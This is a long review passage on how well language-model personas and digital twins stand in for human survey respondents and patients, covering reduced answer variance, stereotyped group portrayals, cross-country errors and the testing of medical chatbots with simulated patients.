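The personas stayed close to the middle of the scale. The within-respondent standard deviation, which measures how much one person's answers vary across the questionnaire, was 1.19 points for employees and 0.79 for personas. Answers to the same question also varied too little between personas. For the median model, the standard deviation on engagement questions was 47% of the employees'.

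A model can match people's average answer even when its own answers barely vary. Thirty employees rated the statement "I don't like changes" 2.07 out of 5 on average. GPT-5.4 mini averaged 1.99, but it answered 2 in 552 of 560 attempts. Other models varied more, but they gave the high and low answers to the wrong personas. Across 31 models, the correlation between a persona's answer and the real person's averaged 0.05. The models relied heavily on each employee's earlier answer about how relevant the changes at work were to them. That earlier answer had a correlation of −0.72 with the personas' answers to the statement, but only −0.14 with the employees' answers.

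The personas' answers also fit together too well. The questionnaire divides each topic into subscales, such as vigour and dedication for engagement. By a standard statistical test, 33% of the pairs of subscales were too closely related to tell apart in the employees' answers, compared with 67% in the models' answers.

The audit also tested mediation paths, in which one thing affects another through a third. Among employees, a better attitude to change was associated with higher engagement, and higher engagement with better performance. The strength of the whole path, which is the product of its two links, was 0.16 (0.42 × 0.39) for employees and 0.42 for the median model.

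Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė then examined seven other paths that had no statistically significant effect among employees. Four of the seven were significant in the combined answers of all the models. The combined sample had 3,673 synthetic respondents, and in a sample that large even a trivial effect can be significant, but the four paths also met the researchers' requirement of a strength above 0.10. On its own sample of about 100, the median model produced two false paths.

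The audit covers one survey in one country, and three quarters of the employees were women. The models also used little or no step-by-step reasoning, although more reasoning did not consistently help the six models tested with it.

### Digital twins and richer profiles

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues tested whether a fuller profile restores the missing variety. Their participants were 1,784 Americans who had already answered over 500 questions for the Twin-2K-500 dataset. In 19 new sub-studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article, the researchers put the same questions to each person and to that person's GPT-4.1 twin.

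| What GPT-4.1 knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, and random answers scored 0.629. Full profiles did not improve accuracy over demographics by a statistically significant margin, but they did improve the correlation, which measures whether people with higher answers have twins with higher answers. If two people answer 2 and 4, twins that answer 3 and 3 are as accurate as twins that answer 3 and 5, since every twin is off by one point, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

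A correlation of 0.20 is weak, partly because the task is hard. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model on the same profiles and on up to 650 participants' answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. Knowing five hundred of a person's answers apparently doesn't help much in predicting how that person will answer an unrelated question.

The researchers describe five distortions:

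- Insufficient individuation: the twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers GPT-4.1 gave with no profile than to the real person's.
- Stereotyping: twins with full profiles answered much like twins with only demographics.
- Representation bias: twins were more accurate for some groups, such as people with more education and income.
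- Ideological bias: twins trusted other people more than their humans did and were more accepting of hiring algorithms.
- Hyper-rationality: twins tended to know the correct answer to factual questions that people got wrong. This would matter to a hospital that wants to know how many patients would answer "don't know" about a discharge summary.

Longer interviews don't reliably solve the problem either. 虎嗅网's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which models predicted how 54 people would respond to new situations. Adding a person's interview raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 40% to 63%. But as the interviews got longer, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 62% to 59%. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 69%, while people matched their own earlier answers 86% of the time.

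### What the errors do to later research

Suppose a hospital plans a trial of a leaflet that should make patients more confident about managing their medicines, and it uses personas as a pilot study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *δ* points between patients with and without the leaflet, each group needs about

$$n = 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

patients, where *σ* is the standard deviation of their answers. If the leaflet adds 0.3 points and patients' answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, the hospital needs 251 patients per group. If the personas' answers have a standard deviation of 0.6, the formula gives 63.

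A trial with 63 real patients per group has only about a 29% chance of detecting the leaflet's effect. A difference must be at least 0.42 points to be significant, so if the trial does find one, the hospital will overestimate the benefit by 40% or more. The personas in this example got the size of the effect right, but the Hewitt and Park studies found that simulations often exaggerate effects. An exaggerated effect would make the planned trial even smaller.

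Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė accept personas for a pilot that only tests the direction of an effect, because 36 of their 37 models got the direction of the main path right. For calculating a sample size, they recommend a statistical model fitted to human answers.

Over-coherence is a problem when researchers develop questionnaires. They usually check whether people answer questions on the same topic consistently. In the audit, the personas' answers were more consistent than people's in 79% of comparisons. A team that tests a draft on personas could approve an unreliable scale, or delete a subscale because it seems to duplicate another.

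Predictions based on synthetic answers can also fail. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used each model's synthetic answers to build a formula that predicts performance from attitudes and engagement, then tested it on real employees. On average, these formulas did worse than assuming everyone performed at the average, whereas a formula built from other employees' answers explained 28% of the variation in performance. Four models' answers worked about as well as human ones, but choosing the model with the highest overall score, MiniMax M3, would have missed them.

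### Which causes have evidence

Some variance compression comes from predicting answers with limited information. If a profile explains a share *R*² of the variation in people's answers, and a model gives its best guess for each person, then the standard deviation of the guesses is

$$\sigma_{\text{guesses}} = \sqrt{R^2}\;\sigma_{\text{people}}$$

If a profile explains 20% of the variation in people's answers, best guesses based on it have only 45% of the standard deviation of those answers. Any method that makes best guesses would reduce the spread in this way, even one that uses no language model. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), a random forest, an older machine-learning method, scored 0.72 on a measure of spread where 1 is the human level. The language models, which included gpt-oss and Gemma 3, scored between 0.67 and 0.85.

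Tuning a model to follow instructions also narrows its answers. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 70B at several stages of tuning with 10,000 answers from 12 countries in the World Values Survey. Before tuning, the standard deviation of the model's answers was 1.22 times that of people's answers. After instruction tuning, it was 0.59 times, while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. Further training on preferences between responses raised the ratio only to 0.64.

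*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports that tuned models' answers varied less than people's. Untuned models' answers varied more but were often invalid, so going back to an untuned model is not an easy fix. Safety training has no consistent effect on variation. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, removing it raised the spread of answers from 0.85 to 0.90 in gpt-oss but lowered it from 0.67 to 0.45 in Gemma 3.

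The reason tuning narrows answers is less certain. One proposal is that the people who rate responses during tuning prefer typical ones. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite evidence that raters favour responses to which an untuned model assigns a higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. It is still conjecture that this preference carries over into survey answers.

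Tuning for helpfulness may also make personas too positive. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) argues that it pushes answers toward a socially approved consensus. In *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) compared GPT-4-turbo personas with 111 Italian students and found the personas more agreeable, extraverted and open, but less conscientious. But the simulated Spanish students in the Ferreira study were less extraverted and more neurotic than real ones, so personas are not positive in every respect. Peng and colleagues think the twins' biases could come from the training text, tuning or the developer's standing instructions, but did not test which.

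Simulated answers also lack the variety that comes from people's separate lives, because the same model produces every persona. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė asked the same persona the same question 20 times, the answers barely changed, so nearly all the variety came from the 11 facts in the profile. When they averaged the answers of all 37 models, the result scored 0.56, lower than any single model. But averaging reduces variety however different the models are, so this result doesn't show whether using several models would help. A fairer test would assign different personas to different models.

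The causes of over-coherence are the least understood. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė hypothesize that a model reduces a profile to one impression, such as "hardworking", and answers everything to match, and that it may also pick a number early on and reuse it for similar statements. Neither hypothesis would explain the answers Carpi and De Vincenzo got from GPT-4-turbo without individual profiles, in which most correlations between traits were weaker than in people's answers. Adding profiles strengthened some correlations but reversed others.

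### Newer models and fine-tuning

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. In the Lithuanian audit, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.74 and the older Opus 4.7 scored 0.79. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best results overall from GPT-4.1. In Park's study, even personas built from interviews and survey answers varied less than people, although they ran on Claude Opus 5.5, the newest model in any of these studies.

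Simple changes to the prompt do little. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė told six models to use the whole scale and answer with natural variability. The within-respondent standard deviation rose from 0.82 to 0.99, but the correlations between questions did not get closer to those in human data. Showing the models three real people's answers had almost no effect.

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on human survey answers, has given conflicting results. Ziaei fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 70B on 100,000 answers from the World Values Survey. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the standard deviation of its answers fell from 0.64 to 0.50 times that of people's answers, and fell most outside Western countries. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of its answers.

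Skobelev and colleagues found that enough fine-tuning brings the variety of a model's answers close to the human level. They measured how often two answers to the same prompt agree, and divided the model's rate by the human rate. For example, if people split evenly between yes and no, two of them agree 50% of the time. If a model says yes 90% of the time, two of its answers agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.64. Before fine-tuning, three of the four small Gemma and Qwen models they tested had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on three large surveys, all four had ratios close to 1.

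They also proved a limit on the error. If *C* is the probability that two answers agree, then

$$|C_{\text{people}} - C_{\text{model}}| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{people}\,\|\,\text{model})}$$

The term under the root, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from people's. As training brings it toward zero, the difference in variety must shrink toward zero too.

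Two differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Ziaei's 70B model learned from pairs of answers, one marked as better, while Skobelev and colleagues trained their models to imitate people's answers directly. When Ziaei used direct imitation on the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B, the standard deviation of its answers fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 times that of people's answers. Ziaei also tested the models on questions that were not in the training data. The proof guarantees human-like variety only where the model's probabilities are already close to people's, and training on some questions may not bring them close on others.

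There is some evidence that the benefits of fine-tuning can carry over to new surveys. Skobelev and colleagues cite work by Xie and others in which fine-tuning a model on 1,000 survey records made its answers more realistic overall on surveys it had not seen. But when Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 answers, its twins did no better overall in the new sub-studies than the ordinary model's twins.

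## How synthetic samples distort social groups

A synthetic sample can have the right average and the right overall spread while describing the groups inside it wrongly. This can happen in several ways:

- Flattening means portraying the members of a social group as more alike than they are.
- Over-determination means treating group membership as a stronger predictor of answers than it is among real people, which makes groups look too different from each other.
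- Misportrayal means giving an outsider's view of a group instead of its members' own.

Flattening and over-determination sound like opposites, but they can be the same error. Suppose half of a town's voters rent their homes and half own them, and 55% of renters and 45% of owners support a new bus lane. In a synthetic sample, 90% of renters and 10% of owners support it. Overall support is 50% in both cases. Statisticians write η² for the share of variance that group membership explains, which is the variance between groups divided by the total variance. For a yes-or-no question the total variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall share who say yes. So

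$$\eta^2_{\text{people}} = \frac{(0.55-0.50)^2}{0.50 \times 0.50} = 0.01 \qquad \eta^2_{\text{personas}} = \frac{(0.90-0.50)^2}{0.50 \times 0.50} = 0.64$$

Group membership explains 1% of the variance among people and 64% among personas. Because the total variance is 0.25 in both samples, the higher variance between persona groups means there is less variance within them. Among renters, the variance is 0.2475 for people and 0.09 for personas.

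The two errors can also occur separately. When every persona in the clinic example answered 3, every group was flattened but no group differed from any other. Flattening can raise η² even when the groups' averages are correct. If two groups average 3.1 and 2.9 and the standard deviation within each is 1, membership explains 1% of the variance. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.1 and the averages stay the same, membership explains 50%. A high η² is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the gap between the averages.

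Misportrayal concerns what the personas say. Simulated renters could disagree with each other as much as real renters do and still all describe renting the way a homeowner imagines it.

### How much group membership explains

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng tested four models on ten questions about American social attitudes from the General Social Survey and 16 questions about values from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. For each question, they gave the models the demographic profiles of about 100 real respondents and asked how each person would answer. They compared the models' answers with a demographic baseline built from other respondents' answers.

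| | American attitudes | Values in 63 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic baseline | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 17.9% |

The percentages show how often each method matched the person's exact answer. No model beat the baseline. When the researchers asked for a probability for each option instead, Sonnet tied with the baseline on American attitudes, but every model stayed at least 11 points behind on values. Giving credit for near misses didn't change the result. The models were much better at reproducing the overall percentages, especially when they gave probabilities. A team that checked only the overall percentages would therefore have missed how poorly the models predicted individual answers.

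Demographics only weakly predict people's opinions, but they strongly predicted the models' simulated opinions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Hu and Collier in which traits such as age, gender and education explained less than 10% of the variation in people's judgements on most subjective tasks. Political views explained about 10% of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles and 60–69% of the simulated variation. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% of the real variation and up to about 67% of the simulated variation, so a bank that relied on the personas would overestimate how much its reputation depended on its customers' politics. The share of real Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories.

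The synthetic samples flattened differences within groups and also widened the gaps between them. With Sonnet, the typical gap between the highest and lowest group was 2.3 times the real gap on American attitudes and 2.5 times on values. Sonnet, the more capable model, exaggerated the effect of demographics more than Haiku did.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng also calculated how often a team using the personas would misidentify the group that holds a view most strongly. With Sonnet's single answers, the team would be wrong in 50% of the American cases and 72% of the values cases. In 28% of the values cases, Sonnet produced a gap of at least 25 points between groups where the real gap was 10 points or less. For Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, the figure reached 41%. On whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real people with different levels of education differed by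 under 5 points, while simulated people differed by 74.

Chance probably accounts for some of the wrong targeting. The human figures come from thousands of people per question, but the simulated ones come from about 100 personas, or roughly 14 for each of the seven political categories. With so few, the wrong group can rank first by chance. Random answers from a sample of that size would also make politics appear to explain about 6% of the variation, but chance can't account for 67%, or for a gap of 74 points.

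The researchers limit their claims to demographic prompting in simulated surveys. They did not test personas built from interviews, prompts that include examples of real answers, or models fine-tuned on survey data, any of which might do better.

### An outsider's view of a group

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argued in *Large language models that replace human participants* that online text rarely identifies its author, so a model told to speak as a blind person will draw on what others write about blind people. They tested this with 3,200 participants in the United States and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small open models, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B and Llama 2 Chat 7B, answered each question 100 times as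 a member of each group.

The researchers used six measures of wording, meaning and position on a five-point scale to test whether each model's answers were closer to group members' own answers or to outsiders' imitations. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons per identity for a question about what it is like to belong to the group in American society. The personas were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, this pattern held in more than half of the comparisons for people with impaired vision and non-binary people, but in only 15 of 48 for White people. It disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic.

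Wang and colleagues suggest that White people rarely mention their own race because they treat it as the norm, so text that does mention it is often written by people of other races. The effect is clearer in the answers GPT-4 gave when playing a person with impaired vision. When asked about immigration, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

Members of a group and outsiders often gave similar answers, so it sometimes means little that a model's answers were closer to the outsiders'. The evidence that models flatten groups is stronger. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure, and 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 usually covered only three of the five points on the scale. Non-binary personas often complained that people ignored their pronouns. Real participants also described disputes over who counts as non-binary,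 and one used both "he" and "they".

Wang and colleagues tried some remedies:

- Calling the persona "Darnell Pierre" instead of "a Black man" usually brought answers closer to those of Black participants, with exceptions such as Black men on Llama 2. It helped less with White personas.
- Raising GPT-4's temperature made its answers more varied, but at 1.4 it began to write nonsense while still falling short of people on three of four measures of variety.
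- Where a team only wants a wide range of reactions to a product, describing hobbies or political leanings gave at least as much variety as naming a race or gender.

These models date from 2023. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to last as long as developers train models on text that doesn't identify its authors. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some later evidence, comparing self-descriptions by 126 Americans with 1,512 personas from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5. The models filled the personas of minority groups with words such as "heritage", "resilience" and "abuela", while people of every race mostly wrote about work, family and daily life. The personas were also too cheerful. On one measure of positive sentiment, Hispanic personas scored 0.81 and Hispanic participants 0.48. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the models'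 prompts named a race and the questions put to people did not, although prompts for synthetic surveys usually name one too.

An outsider's view can also produce wrong numbers. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) compares language models' answers with a survey of France, Italy, Poland and Sweden, where adults under 35 were lonelier than those aged 65 and over in every country. In France, the younger group averaged 5.05 and the older group 4.06 on a scale from 3 to 9. Mistral Small 4 was nearly right about the younger group, at 5.09, but put the older group at 6.02. It also reversed the order in Italy and Poland, as did GPT-5.6 Terra. DeepSeek V4 Flash got the order right in all four countries but underestimated loneliness in both age groups.

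The reversals fit the stereotype that older people are lonely, though the study did not test what caused them. A city that used the Mistral personas to plan a befriending service would target the wrong age group. For Mistral and GPT-5.6 Terra, prompting the model for the distribution of scores in each age group gave a more accurate age gap than simulating individuals did, in all four countries.

### What invented biographies add

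A researcher who finds demographic personas too thin may ask a model to fill in the rest of each person's life. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what this does to a sample. They started with 1,000 profiles per American state, drawn from census data on age, sex, race and state. They then had models extend the profiles in different ways:

1. adding facts such as income and occupation, chosen from fixed categories
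2. also adding subjective traits, such as political affiliation and leisure preferences
3. writing a free-form life story.

The models were Athene 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mixtral 8x7B, Nemotron 70B and Qwen 2.5, and together they generated about a million personas.

Profiles containing only census data came closest to the real result of the 2024 presidential election. The simulated electorate moved further left as the models wrote more. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the life stories and cast the votes, the Democratic candidate won every state. The same shift appeared in simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections, even though their results were presumably in the training data. Asking the models to be neutral made no substantial difference.

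The drift extended beyond voting. Personas with more invented detail were more likely to prefer an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to those questions, so they could show that the biographies changed the answers but not that the changes made them less accurate.

Li and colleagues attribute the leftward lean to models writing flattering biographies. The life stories were more positive than the shorter profiles and full of words such as "proud", "family" and "community", with little about hardship. That would explain why a million invented Americans lean left, but the researchers did not test it, for example by writing gloomier biographies and rerunning the election. Another model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right, so subtracting a standard amount of leftward bias would not correct the results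 for every model.

These results are consistent with the finding that Park's two-hour interviews improved accuracy. An interview adds facts about a real person, while an invented biography adds the model's assumptions about people of that age, sex, race and state.

### People who belong to several groups

Synthetic samples seem most useful for people whose combination of traits is rare in surveys, such as Black Republicans. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) tested whether models use all the traits in such a combination. The study compared simulated answers with real answers from 15 Pew surveys from 2017 to 2021, for every combination of up to three traits that at least 20 respondents shared. The models were GPT-5.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

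Among real people, the effects of different traits roughly add up. If 50% of Americans, 60% of women and 45% of Catholics support a policy, then about 50 + 10 − 5 = 55% of Catholic women should support it. If a model uses both traits, its errors for Catholic women should also resemble its errors for women plus its errors for Catholics. But in 75–82% of cases, the models' errors for people with two traits were closer to their errors for one of the traits alone. By the researchers' calibration for GPT-4o mini, this rate would be about 40% if the model combined the traits perfectly and about 84% if it ignored one of them. When given three traits, the models behaved as if they had been given at most two in at least 90% of cases.

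The models often ignored an important trait. Race and religion had the strongest influence on real people's answers, but the models kept race 9.5 percentage points less often than its influence warranted, and gender 12.5 points more often. GPT-4o mini was especially likely to drop minority identities, such as Black, Hispanic or Jewish, and kept "White" too often. Telling a model to consider both traits didn't help. Untuned Llama 3.1 8B neglected race about as much as the tuned version, so in that model the problem came from the original training text.

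Over-determination was not uniform in these results. GPT-4o mini made men and women, and supporters of different parties, almost twice as distinctive as they really are, but it did not exaggerate differences by race. A synthetic sample can therefore overstate one social division and understate another.

In Rennard and Xypolopoulos's study, simulated answers within each group varied more than people's, which seems to contradict the finding that models flatten groups. The response format may explain the difference. Rennard and Xypolopoulos mainly asked each model to distribute 1,000 imaginary respondents across the options, while Wang and colleagues had models write one answer at a time. Ahnert's team also found that asking for probabilities best preserved the variation within a group.

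Adding traits to a persona can distort answers for the groups that most need accurate data. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 13B and Qwen3 4B up to eight facts about American respondents to the World Values Survey. This brought no clear overall improvement over asking the same questions without a profile. Results for most questions barely changed, and the largest distortions affected a few questions and underrepresented groups.

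### Countries and languages

Most tests of synthetic samples use American surveys, and models learn from text that overrepresents English speakers and Western countries. Chuyao Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, cites a comparison of five GPT models with survey data from 107 countries and territories. When given no instructions about culture, the models gave answers closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt improved the match for most countries, but errors remained.

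In Wang's study, simulated answers matched national averages almost entirely because the models were told each respondent's country. The study used Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to simulate answers to 42 European Social Survey questions from respondents in 30 countries. When Qwen was given only a person's age and gender, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country raised it to 0.52. Adding more facts to the profiles did not consistently improve the results, and within each country the simulated answers were almost uncorrelated with those of the real individuals.

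Wang concludes that the country name acts as a single assumption about everyone who lives there. The answers can't show whether that assumption comes from survey results, news or stereotypes, but it wasn't very accurate. Averaging the survey results of a country's neighbours ranked countries about as well as the model did, and estimated their actual scores with less than a third of the model's error. Larger models might do better than these two.

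Some apparent cultural errors are errors about the answer scale. On questions where a higher number meant less agreement, Qwen often ranked the countries backwards. On the question of whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, its ranking had a correlation of −0.82 with the real one. Stating in the prompt what the lowest and highest numbers meant fixed most of these reversals.

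Results outside Europe and the United States are mixed. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante and Verelst, 2025) found that synthetic answers to a Chilean survey were more than 90% accurate on questions about trust, but accuracy varied widely on other questions. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* cites a Singaporean study by Tan and others that found simulations more accurate for personas who were young, male, Chinese and Christian. Because Singapore has large Malay and Indian minorities, personas could look accurate on average while poorly representing the people a ministry most wants to hear from.

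The language of the prompt also affects the answers, though perhaps less than one might expect. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, the Lithuanian audit described earlier, switching between Lithuanian and English moved each answer by an average of 0.26 points. That figure compares each model's answers across the two languages, so it doesn't show which language is closer to what Lithuanians think. Wang cites one test in which the prompt language made no difference to the accuracy of survey predictions. Translation also can't supply views that nobody has written down, and Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson point out that models are unlikely to have learned much from cultures that pass on knowledge by speech, or from the 37% of the world's population who, by a 2021 estimate, had never been online.

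### Whether human surveys do any better

Defenders of synthetic samples can reply that surveys of people also misrepresent small groups. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulations of human behaviour, left out combined identities because too few people in its surveys shared them. A typical Pew survey includes about thirty Black Republicans. Even with perfectly random sampling, an estimate that half of Black Republicans support a policy would have a margin of error of about ±18 percentage points, so a simulation that was wrong by ten points could still be closer than the survey.

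Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured how often this is a real advantage. They randomly split each group of respondents into two halves and calculated what share of one half would have to change their answers to match the other half. They then made the same comparison between GPT-4o mini's answers and those of the whole group.

| Traits that define the group | Difference between two halves of the group | Difference between GPT-4o mini and the group |
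|---|---|---|
| One | 7.9% | 21.2% |
| Two | 12.0% | 23.8% |
| Three | 14.7% | 26.9% |

Human samples became less reliable as groups got smaller, but for groups defined by three traits, the model's error was still nearly twice that of the human samples. The comparison only included groups with at least 40 respondents, so it provides little evidence about groups with only a handful.

A simulation might be more accurate than a survey that reached only five members of a group. Across the studies in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, the average answer of GPT-4.1's digital twins was about as accurate as the average of ten randomly chosen people. But that estimate comes from the whole sample, and the twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes. A survey team can also reduce its error by finding more respondents, while adding personas doesn't change the model's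 bias.

Human samples can be biased as well as small. The loneliness study compared a sample recruited largely by dialling random phone numbers with one drawn from online panels of volunteers. In France, the loneliness gap between younger and older adults was nearly twice as large in the first sample (1.00 points) as in the second (0.52). Still, younger adults were lonelier in both samples in all four countries, and two of the three models got this wrong in at least two countries. *Synthetic social data* (2025) argues more generally that even small, unrepresentative human samples often give more accurate insights than language models.

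A statistical method called multilevel regression and post-stratification gives researchers a better option than relying on either thirty respondents or a thousand personas. It estimates opinion in a small group by using data from the larger groups that overlap with it, then weights the results to match the population. For Black Republicans, it can use answers from all Black respondents and all Republicans. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tried a much simpler version, adding up the real effects of each trait as in the example of Catholic women. For groups defined by two traits, this version's average error was 6.2%, about a quarter of GPT-4o mini's.

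This method still needs a human survey that includes the larger groups. Where no such survey exists, as for speakers of a language that pollsters never use, a simulation may be the only estimate available. Nobody can check that estimate against the group's own answers, and the people it describes have had no input into it.

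## Simulated patients in healthcare research

Health researchers use synthetic personas in three main ways. Simulated patients talk to medical chatbots so that developers can test the chatbots. Simulated readers judge whether letters or leaflets are clear, and simulated respondents fill in questionnaires about symptoms, attitudes or treatment preferences. Each use requires a different kind of accuracy. Simulated patients must describe an illness as incompletely as people do, simulated readers must be confused by the same passages that confuse people, and simulated respondents must differ from each other as much as patients do.

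### Testing medical chatbots

In *SIM-UT* (2026), developers tested a South African chatbot for hearing problems with simulated users, combining 37 scenarios, such as an ear emergency in a child, with five personas. Each user exchanged up to ten messages with the chatbot, and an audiologist reviewed the results.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether such tests predict how people will fare. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being the patient, choose a level of care and name the conditions they had in mind. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama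 3 or Command R+ as an assistant. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. Each simulated patient received a scenario and consulted one of the same three assistants. The researchers ran each combination of scenario and assistant ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

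| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the assistants | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the assistants | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The simulation would have misled a health service about whether to offer the assistants. Among real people, the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using an assistant, so the assistants did worse than a search engine. Those odds imply that no more than about 48% of the control group named a relevant condition. Simulated patients scored higher than that, which would have made the assistants look better than a search engine.

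The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, either all ten runs chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. If each run had an independent 57% chance of being right, this would happen in only about 1 in 260 combinations. Repeating a conversation ten times therefore added almost no information about the level of care.

The simulation also did not show which scenarios people would find hard. For each assistant, Bean and colleagues fitted a line that predicted people's score on a scenario from the simulated patients' score. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did 10 points better on a scenario, people did too. For the level of care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, but they could hardly have been close to 1, because simulated scores that jump between 0% and 100% produce a shallow slope even if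 they rank the scenarios perfectly. For naming conditions, the slopes were between −0.17 and −0.01, which indicates no relationship, although each line was fitted to only ten scenarios, so a modest relationship is still possible.

### What real users did differently

People made mistakes both in what they told the assistant and in what they did with its answers. Bean and colleagues closely read 30 of the human conversations and found that in 16, the first message left out information the assistant needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the assistant asked. Some people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which led the assistant to discuss stress. One person held back a symptom to check the assistant's suggestions against it.

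The assistants mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of all conversations with people. People included one in their final answers about half as often. On average, an assistant suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were correct. People listed 1.33, of which 39% were correct. People were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

The assistants also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. An assistant told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

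The researchers instructed GPT-4o, playing the patient, to use lay language, keep its messages short and invent no symptoms. They did not instruct it to forget symptoms or ignore good advice. They closely read only the human conversations, so their analysis doesn't prove that simulated patients scored higher because they shared more information. A customer service study makes that explanation more likely. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) gave 31 simulated users and 451 people the same 165 tasks. The simulated users provided more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong.

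Bean's participants were also role-playing, so the experiment compares simulated role-players with human ones. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully than someone reading about one, or might be too frightened to describe it well.

### Newer models and more difficult patients

Bean and colleagues collected their human data between August and October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three assistants. Newer assistants may ask better questions, which would help people who leave out information. A newer model might also play a more lifelike patient. These changes could narrow or widen the gap between simulated and human results. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (August 2026) still relies on Bean and colleagues' results for how well members of the public do with a chatbot.

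That paper also describes how Ramaswamy and others tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service. When the patient's family or friends played down the symptoms, the service's advice in borderline cases was much more likely to change, mostly toward less urgent care. A test in which every patient reports symptoms plainly would not reveal this weakness.

Developers have since built simulated patients who are harder to help. *ResidencyRL* (2026) uses Gemini 3.5 Flash to play patients who hide an emergency, blame it on something harmless and resist going to hospital. A patient with little medical knowledge might mention "the little white heart pill" instead of naming the drug. Before sending a reply, the model checks it for eleven faults, including being too cooperative. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) modifies an existing simulator, PatientSim, so that its patients are vaguer about where a pain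 is or when it began. *VeriSim* (2026) adds other kinds of poor communication to test how well medical models perform.

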